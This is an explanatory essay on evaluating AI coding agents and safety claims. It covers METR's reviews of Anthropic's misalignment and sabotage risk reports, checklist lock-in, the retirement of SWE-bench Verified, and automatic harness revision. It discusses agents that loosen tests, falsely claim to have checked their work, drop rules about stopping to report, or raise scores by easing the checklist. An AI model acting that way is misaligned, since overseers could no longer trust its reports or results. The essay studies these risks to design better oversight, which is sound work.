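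Mistakes in an answer key matter most when systems are nearly perfect. Suppose a test has 100 questions and the key is wrong on four. An older system answers 92 of the other 96 correctly and makes the same four mistakes as the key, so it scores 96. A newer system answers 95 of the 96 correctly and also gets the other four right, but it scores only 95 and ranks below the older system despite being more accurate. The effect would have been negligible when systems scored around 50, which is one reason a test can become less trustworthy without anyone changing it.

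Physics tests seem to have this problem more widely. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had experts re-grade leading benchmarks and found that there were broken evaluations and that the best models were already close to the maximum score.

Chandra and colleagues found the faulty solutions because a strong agent's answers disagreed with them. If every agent had made the same mistake as the expert, nobody would have had a reason to look again. An evaluator should therefore recheck some passes as well as the failures, and regrade every system with any corrected answer key. Whoever rechecks an answer should work it out from the original material before reading the system's explanation, since a convincing explanation can make a wrong answer look right.

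### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The best public example of outsiders judging such a procedure is METR's work on Anthropic's reports. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about its main conclusion, that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026.

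They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. These criticisms of Anthropic's evidence and methods are not evidence that AI-written tests are worse than others.

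The reason for agreeing that one model is safe matters when judging the next. If a company considers a model safe because good safeguards would stop it from doing serious harm, the argument may still hold for a somewhat stronger model, but if the reason is that the model isn't capable of serious harm, each improvement weakens the argument. The next report could then use the same format and reach the same conclusion with much less to support it.

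The reviewers' doubt about detection concerns sensitivity, the chance that an assessment finds a problem that exists. Suppose, for illustration, that a new model has a 5% chance of being seriously misaligned and that the assessment never raises a false alarm. If the assessment would catch 95% of misaligned models, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.3%. If it would catch only 60%, a clean result lowers the chance to about 2%, roughly eight times as high. The two clean results would look identical in a report, so readers need to know the sensitivity, or at least how the developer tried to measure it.

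Sensitivity was also in dispute before August. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. In May, METR reviewed a different report, on the risks of automated research, and agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found the evidence inadequate.

Outsiders know about the October criticisms because METR published them. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing. METR made small changes after Anthropic's comments and kept all its conclusions. The public version of the risk report also numbers the claims in its argument, so readers can see which ones the reviewers doubted.

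The reviewers relied entirely on the internal version of the report. It contained examples, withheld from the public version, that made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version therefore know that the examples reflect badly on the monitoring, but can't judge how serious they are.

METR had much more access for its next assessment, but it could publish less of what it saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so that confidential information wouldn't help other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

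In a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Outsiders learned of this disagreement about whether a standard had been met only because someone other than the developer had applied the standard and could publish the result.

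### How a provider's paperwork becomes the standard

Company documents like these can become the standard where a law is vague, as with the delayed European standards. Just Security gives another example from US employment law, which forbids unjustified racial and sexual disparities in hiring but doesn't explain how to measure them. Federal guidelines from 1978 filled that gap by setting out how to compare groups' pass rates, what difference counts as a problem, and what kind of study shows that a test predicts job performance.

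Those guidelines were written for paper-and-pencil tests. Employers now use AI to screen applicants, and neither Congress nor the regulator has produced equivalent guidelines for these tools. Employers therefore decide for themselves what the law requires, and their internal documents are becoming the working standard. They take some risk in doing so, since a court may reject that standard. Job applicants have no way of knowing that a company may have written the standard by which a court will judge their case.

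*The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* also describes how an early draft can shape later ones. If engineers write a rule and lawyers then review it, or the other way round, the second group tends to work within the first group's terms. The article therefore recommends that the two groups draft together. If a model writes the first version of a company's safety tests, its draft could constrain later reviewers in the same way, though the article doesn't discuss AI-written drafts.

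The United States may soon provide a test of how far companies' own documents shape an official standard. Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

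The auditors may therefore start before they have a common standard. For the first few weeks, they would find it easiest to check whether each company follows its own procedures. If the January standards are then partly based on those procedures, the companies' present choices could last for years. But the standards might instead be demanding and independent.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) likewise argues that it is too early to talk about auditing and verification, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training made the models safer or only better at those tests. On this view, an auditor learns little about a model's safety by confirming that the company ran its usual tests.

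Customers can lose the ability to check even earlier, when they sign a contract. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a prominent US law school that nearly licensed an AI system on terms that prohibited any "test or review" of it. The school got the restriction removed in last-minute negotiations. If the clause was standard in the vendor's contracts, less careful customers may have accepted it. US federal agencies have more protection because government rules require them to keep the ability to test the AI systems they buy.

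### Steps for an evaluator

An evaluator can keep an inherited procedure and still notice what it leaves out. The clinic company is deciding whether a new coding agent may add minor changes to the main code without a person's approval.

1. State the decision and the risks before opening the old checklist. The evaluator writes down what the agent will be able to do, how that could go wrong, and what result would lead the company to refuse. For this agent, the list includes loosened tests, patients' names in logs and false claims to have checked something. The old checklist covers none of these explicitly.

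2. Check that the company may run the tests it needs. This means reading the contract, making sure the test system can't reach real patients' records or the internet unless the test requires it, and confirming this by trying to connect. A statement in the agent's instructions that it has no access is not a safeguard.

3. Run the old tests on both the old agent and the new one. This preserves the comparison over time. The evaluator should record who or what wrote each test, which model grades it and when anyone last checked the answer key.

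4. Add tests from people or models with no part in the old ones. A clinic receptionist, a tester from another company and a model from a different family could each propose some after seeing the agent's permissions and the company's past incidents, but not the existing tests. If a model contributes, the evaluator should measure how often it misses the same seeded faults as the agent.

5. Look into surprising results in both directions. Someone who knows the work rechecks the new agent's failures and a random sample of its passes, without knowing which agent produced them.

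6. Report what the procedure cannot detect, next to the results. The report should also name who could have refused the agent and what evidence would reverse the decision.

The last step is the easiest to leave out because a list of passed tests looks complete without it. The company's report might include this table. The results are invented for this example, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

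| Risk | Test | Result | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent loosens a test | 60 tasks where that is the easiest way to pass | 0 cases | A rate of up to 6% on such tasks |
| It puts a patient's name in a log | 40 tasks with invented patient records | 1 case | A rate of anywhere from almost 0% to 13% |
| It falsely claims to have checked its work | 50 tasks with a broken testing tool | 4 cases | A rate of 2% to 19% |
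| Its changes cause trouble weeks later | None | Unknown | Anything |

Suppose the company decided beforehand not to let the agent merge its own changes if it made false claims in more than 5% of such tasks. The measured rate is 8%, so it can't, even though it scored higher than its predecessor on the old checklist. It can still propose changes for people to review.

The company should repeat the assessment when the agent's permissions change, not only when a new version comes out. METR (2026) similarly favours regular assessments of a developer as a whole over the usual practice of assessing one model at its public release. These assessments can include models that staff already use internally and the public has never seen.

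## Revising and retiring a procedure

The clinic company can reassess its coding agent as often as it likes, but the results depend on a checklist that may be out of date. The company now knows that the list never covered altered tests, but it still uses the list, partly because so much else depends on it.

### Why procedures outlast their reasons

Economists have studied a similar problem with technologies. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled people choosing between technologies that improve as more people adopt them (increasing returns). Chance events can give one technology an early lead, the lead attracts more users, and everyone can end up using an inferior one. His example in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) is an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of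 the road. Once enough drivers happen to choose one side, the rest follow. A small reward for switching would then persuade almost no one.

A poor outcome is possible even without chance events. Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, a survey of the debate, reproduces Arthur's figures for what the next user gains from each of two technologies:

| Earlier adoptions of that technology | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
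| Gain from A | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Gain from B | 4 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

The first user chooses A, which offers 10, over B, which offers 4. Everyone after that does the same, so B never gets the users who would have improved it. If everyone had chosen B, each user after about the 30th would have gained more than from A, and the group's total gain would have been higher after about 60 users.

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, applied this reasoning to the typewriter keyboard. The QWERTY layout came partly from attempts to stop an early machine's typebars from jamming. Later machines avoided the problem, but by then typists were learning to touch-type on QWERTY. David identified three causes of lock-in, and the clinic company's checklist is subject to all of them:

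- The parts of a system have to fit together. A keyboard suits only people who know its layout, and the company's context file, model grader and blocking software all use the same checklist items.
- A shared standard becomes cheaper for each user as it spreads. New reviewers at the company can learn the list from any colleague.
- Some investments are hard to transfer. Typists would have had to retrain, and the company can't directly compare years of old scores with scores from a new list.

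David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, extended the argument to organizations, comparing their information channels and codes to long-lasting equipment.

But the keyboard may not be a good example. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than its best-known rival, the Dvorak layout. According to Puffert, they showed that the most dramatic claims for Dvorak came from dubious experiments, and cited studies that put its advantage at 2% to 6% at most. That is too little to justify retraining typists.

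In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis also argue that a standard can be hard to change without being a mistake. It may be as good as the alternatives, or its faults may have been impossible to foresee. They count lock-in as an avoidable error only if people could have known about a better option that was worth switching to, and they consider such cases very hard to prove.

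Puffert offers British coal wagons as a strong example of inefficiency. Small, outdated wagons remained in use until the mid-twentieth century, although one historian estimated that modern ones would have cut railway operating costs by about 56%. Many of the wagons belonged to the collieries, regulations protected those owners, and the railways would have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone. The wagons could be replaced only after the government nationalized both industries. Still, Puffert isn't certain the case meets Liebowitz and Margolis's test, because nobody has worked out whether the necessary reforms would have been worth their cost.

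It is unclear how far this scepticism applies inside a company. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) found no empirical support for claims of inferior lock-in in private markets, but noted that less is known about other settings. No competitor can profit by selling the clinic company's reviewers a better internal checklist. However, a manager can tell all the reviewers to switch on the same day, which nobody could do with the world's typists, but must first discover that the checklist needs replacing.

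### When to replace a procedure

The company should replace a procedure when the expected loss from keeping it exceeds the cost of switching. Suppose it thinks a new checklist has a 70% chance of catching 30 more faults a year and a 30% chance of catching no more than the old one. If each missed fault costs $600, keeping the old list has an expected cost of 0.7 × 30 × $600 = $12,600 a year. Switching has these one-time costs:

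| Cost of switching | Amount |
|---|---|
| Writing, testing and approving the new list | $5,000 |
| Updating the software, the context file and other teams' copies | $3,000 |
| Slower reviews while people learn | $8,000 |
| Rescoring old work so that results remain comparable | $6,000 |
| Total | $22,000 |

If the company expects to use the new list for only one year, it should keep the old one. Over two years, keeping the old list would cost $25,200, so switching is worthwhile. Rare harms can change the answer. If the new list would also reduce the yearly chance of a $1 million data leak by one percentage point, the expected savings rise by $10,000 a year, and switching pays for itself within the first year. Nobody can estimate that reduction precisely, so the decision-maker should write down the guess and check whether a slightly different guess would reverse the decision.

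The company should leave the money already spent on the old checklist out of the calculation, but include costs that fall on other people. The engineering team would pay for a new list, while clinics and patients suffer from many of the faults it would catch, so, as with the coal wagons, the team has too little reason to make the change.

Losing the ability to compare new results with old ones is a real drawback, even when the new procedure is clearly better. The research group Epoch AI runs its own version of a well-known coding benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the group upgraded the test software and token limits in February 2026, and models' scores rose significantly although the models hadn't changed. Epoch AI reran key models and now shows only the new results by default. The clinic company could do the same only if it had kept the work it reviewed, because ticked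 boxes alone can't be rescored.

### Steps for revising or retiring

1. Set a review date when adopting the procedure. Six months is reasonable for a checklist that applies to fast-changing AI systems. If nobody reviews it by then, a rule about style can lapse automatically. A safety rule should stay in force, but the company shouldn't use an overdue checklist to give an AI system more freedom.

2. Decide which events will trigger an earlier review. These should include a new model, whether it does the work or grades it, a serious fault that the procedure missed, and a change in a law or contract. A change in the software itself can also make a procedure wrong, as happened with one of the kernel's review guides. Another useful trigger is a score that has stopped rising, since the remaining failures may be faults in the test.

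3. Try working without the procedure. The company may find that it doesn't need a replacement. It could drop one item for a random half of low-risk changes and have a second reviewer look for what the first one missed. An item that hasn't failed a change all year may be useless, or it may be preventing the fault because the agent reads it too. To find out, the company has to remove every copy, as in its context-file tests, and should use a test environment if the fault could harm a patient.

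4. Run the old and new procedures on the same work, and have experts judge the cases where they disagree.

5. Record why the company dropped the old procedure. The record should include its last version, the evidence against it, its replacement and any decisions that relied on it. If the old checklist helped an agent gain permission to merge its own changes, someone should review that permission. The company also needs to remove every copy, because an agent that finds an old one may follow it or use it to draft the next checklist.

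### A parallel run on 400 past cases

Suppose the company scores 400 past changes with its old rubric and a proposed new one:

| | New rubric passes | New rubric fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rubric passes | 300 | 36 | 336 |
| Old rubric fails | 12 | 52 | 64 |
| Total | 312 | 88 | 400 |

The rubrics agree on 352 changes. The pass rate falls from 84% to 78%, although the work is identical. Without this comparison, a manager might think the agent had become worse.

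McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain the drop. It uses only the 48 changes on which the rubrics disagree. If the rubrics were equally strict, those disagreements would split roughly evenly, like the results of 48 coin tosses. The test statistic is

(36 − 12)² / (36 + 12) = 576 / 48 = 12.

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value of 12 or more only about once in 2,000 tries. The new rubric is almost certainly stricter on this kind of work, though not necessarily better.

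To find out, experts judge the 48 disputed changes without seeing either rubric's verdict. The table shows two possible results.

| | If the new rubric is better | If it is merely stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes that only the new rubric rejects | 30 | 18 |
| Sound changes that only the new rubric rejects | 6 | 18 |
| Faulty changes that only the old rubric rejects | 3 | 6 |
| Sound changes that only the old rubric rejects | 9 | 6 |
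| Disputed changes that the new rubric judges correctly | 39 of 48 | 24 of 48 |

In the first case, the new rubric catches 27 more faults than the old one and rejects three fewer sound changes. In the second, it catches 12 more faults but rejects 12 more sound changes. The new rubric may still be worthwhile there if a missed fault costs much more than an unnecessary repair. But the company might get the same result far more cheaply by raising the pass mark on the old rubric.

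The experts should also check some of the 300 changes that both rubrics passed, especially if similar models drafted the rubrics. If they check 60 at random and find no faults, up to about 6% of the 300, or 18 changes, could still be faulty. If the new rubric's writers drew on any of the 400 changes, the company needs fresh ones for the comparison, because a rubric can fit the examples its writers saw and do worse on others.

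### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

In 2026 OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified, a much more widely used standard. It contains 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, a model gets a description of a problem and must repair the code, and hidden tests check whether it succeeded. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, and other developers soon began reporting their scores on it when they announced new models.

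OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it. Progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious problems in 59.4% of the tasks:

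- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description hadn't requested. One description covered a single fault, but the tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

The 138 tasks were unusually hard, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set. Still, about 82 of them were flawed, which is 16% of all 500 tasks. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%. A model that solved every task except those 82 would score about 84%. The best score was already 80.9%, which left little room to measure real improvement.

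Models had also seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them it recalled an option that the hidden tests required but the description didn't explicitly request. A model could therefore score higher because it remembered more of the answers.

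People largely built this benchmark. They wrote the original code and tests, and software engineers reviewed 1,699 candidate tasks to select the 500, with three experts checking each one. Lock-in and hidden faults can therefore affect human-written standards too. Even after careful human review at the start, the benchmark needed another review once better models had made the remaining faults more important.

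The replacement didn't last long either. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark from Scale AI, but withdrew the recommendation in July after finding almost 30% of its tests broken, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. A separate audit of the whole set, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. Even when the old standard has a known fault, its replacement still needs testing.

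A flawed benchmark can be labeled or repaired instead of retired. Epoch AI still publishes SWE-bench Verified results but labels the benchmark "Flawed". The maintainers of Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line work, repaired 28 of its 89 tasks for version 2.1.

### Letting AI revise procedures

If revising a procedure takes so much work, it is tempting to let an AI do it. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, built a system that automatically revises a coding agent's harness, including its instructions, tools and stored lessons. Each round works like this:

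1. The coding agent attempts all 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2 twice.
2. A second agent examines the records and reports why attempts succeeded or failed.
3. A third agent edits the harness. For each edit, it records the evidence, the likely cause of the failure, the tasks it expects to fix and the tasks it might break.
4. The next round compares those predictions with the results, and the system reverses edits that didn't work.

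All three agents used GPT-5.4. Over ten rounds and about 32 hours, the success rate rose from 69.7% to 77.0%, compared with 71.9% for OpenAI's human-designed Codex harness. One edit addressed a task in which the agent had produced a correct image and then deleted it while tidying up. The revised harness blocked the deletion, and both attempts succeeded.

Much of the improvement came from tools and specific lessons. Adding only the twelve stored lessons to the original harness raised its score to 75.3%, whereas adding only the revised general instructions lowered it to 67.4%. That drop is equivalent to two tasks, so it may be due to chance.

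The 77.0% probably overstates how well the harness would do on new work, because the system revised the harness and chose the best version using the same 89 tasks. Lin and colleagues also tried the finished harness on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark OpenAI had retired two months earlier. The success rate rose only from 75.2% to 75.6%, though the agent used 12% fewer tokens. The harness did improve the scores of three models from other developers on the original tasks, by 5.1 to 10.1 percentage points.

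Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tested a version of the method on tasks it hadn't used for revision. They divided Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 tasks for revising the harness, 10 for choosing the best version and 34 for the final test. Across three models, the average score was 63.2% both before and after revision. With 34 test tasks, they could have missed a small gain. They also used fewer rounds than Lin and colleagues and left out an agent that looks up other teams' methods. A simpler use of the computing time, in which an agent made five attempts at each task and chose its own best answer, averaged 72.3%, compared with 67.4% for a harness revised without access to the tests.

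### What a score-driven revision might drop

An automatic reviser improves what its score measures, which in Lin and colleagues' system was only the chance of solving a task in one attempt. Suppose an agent has a rule to stop and tell a person when it can't check its work. On 100 tasks, it solves 70, fails 20 and stops on 10. Without the rule, it guesses on those 10 and gets four right. A reviser using this score would favor deleting the rule because the score rises from 70 to 74, but the company would then receive six more faulty results that look finished.

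Rules about keeping logs or asking permission could disappear in the same way, since following them takes time and rarely helps solve a task. Lin and colleagues don't report that this happened. They barred the reviser from changing the model's settings, the tests or the system that records the agent's actions, and from deleting the original instructions. But those instructions contained only three rules about behaviour, and the reviser could delete anything later rounds had added.

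The reviser correctly predicted about half of the tasks that its edits would fix, but only 11% of those that would start failing. The agent attempted all 89 tasks again in the next round, so the system could detect new failures. But if an edit makes the agent's reports less honest and no task measures honesty, the results give the system no reason to reverse the edit.

### The case for frequent automatic revision

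There is still a good case for automatic revision, partly because it could reduce lock-in. A harness designed for one model may not suit the next, and people struggle to keep up with new releases. An organization is less likely to keep a bad rule if revising it takes hours instead of months. OpenAI's engineers already have agents make recurring repairs to their codebase. The reviser also records the evidence for each edit and its expected effect, which is more than most human-written checklists include.

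Automatic revision may be most useful in unfamiliar settings with detailed feedback. Wang and colleagues tested agents on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules players have to discover. When Claude Opus 4.8 could revise its whole harness during play, its average score rose from 43.3 to 77.5. This shows that an agent can adapt its methods usefully, though the revisions were for individual games and might not work elsewhere.

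The clinic company could let an AI revise its coding agent's working instructions every week, provided each edit improves results on tasks the reviser hasn't seen. An edit also must not reduce the share of planted faults that reviewers catch or the share of obstacles that the agent reports. A person has to approve any edit that affects records or permissions.

The checklist for judging the agent should stay outside this process. A reviser that tries to raise the agent's pass rate could succeed by making the checklist easier. An AI can still propose changes to the checklist, but the company should test them like any other draft. Rules that the reviser may not delete also need a review date, or the protection becomes another form of lock-in.
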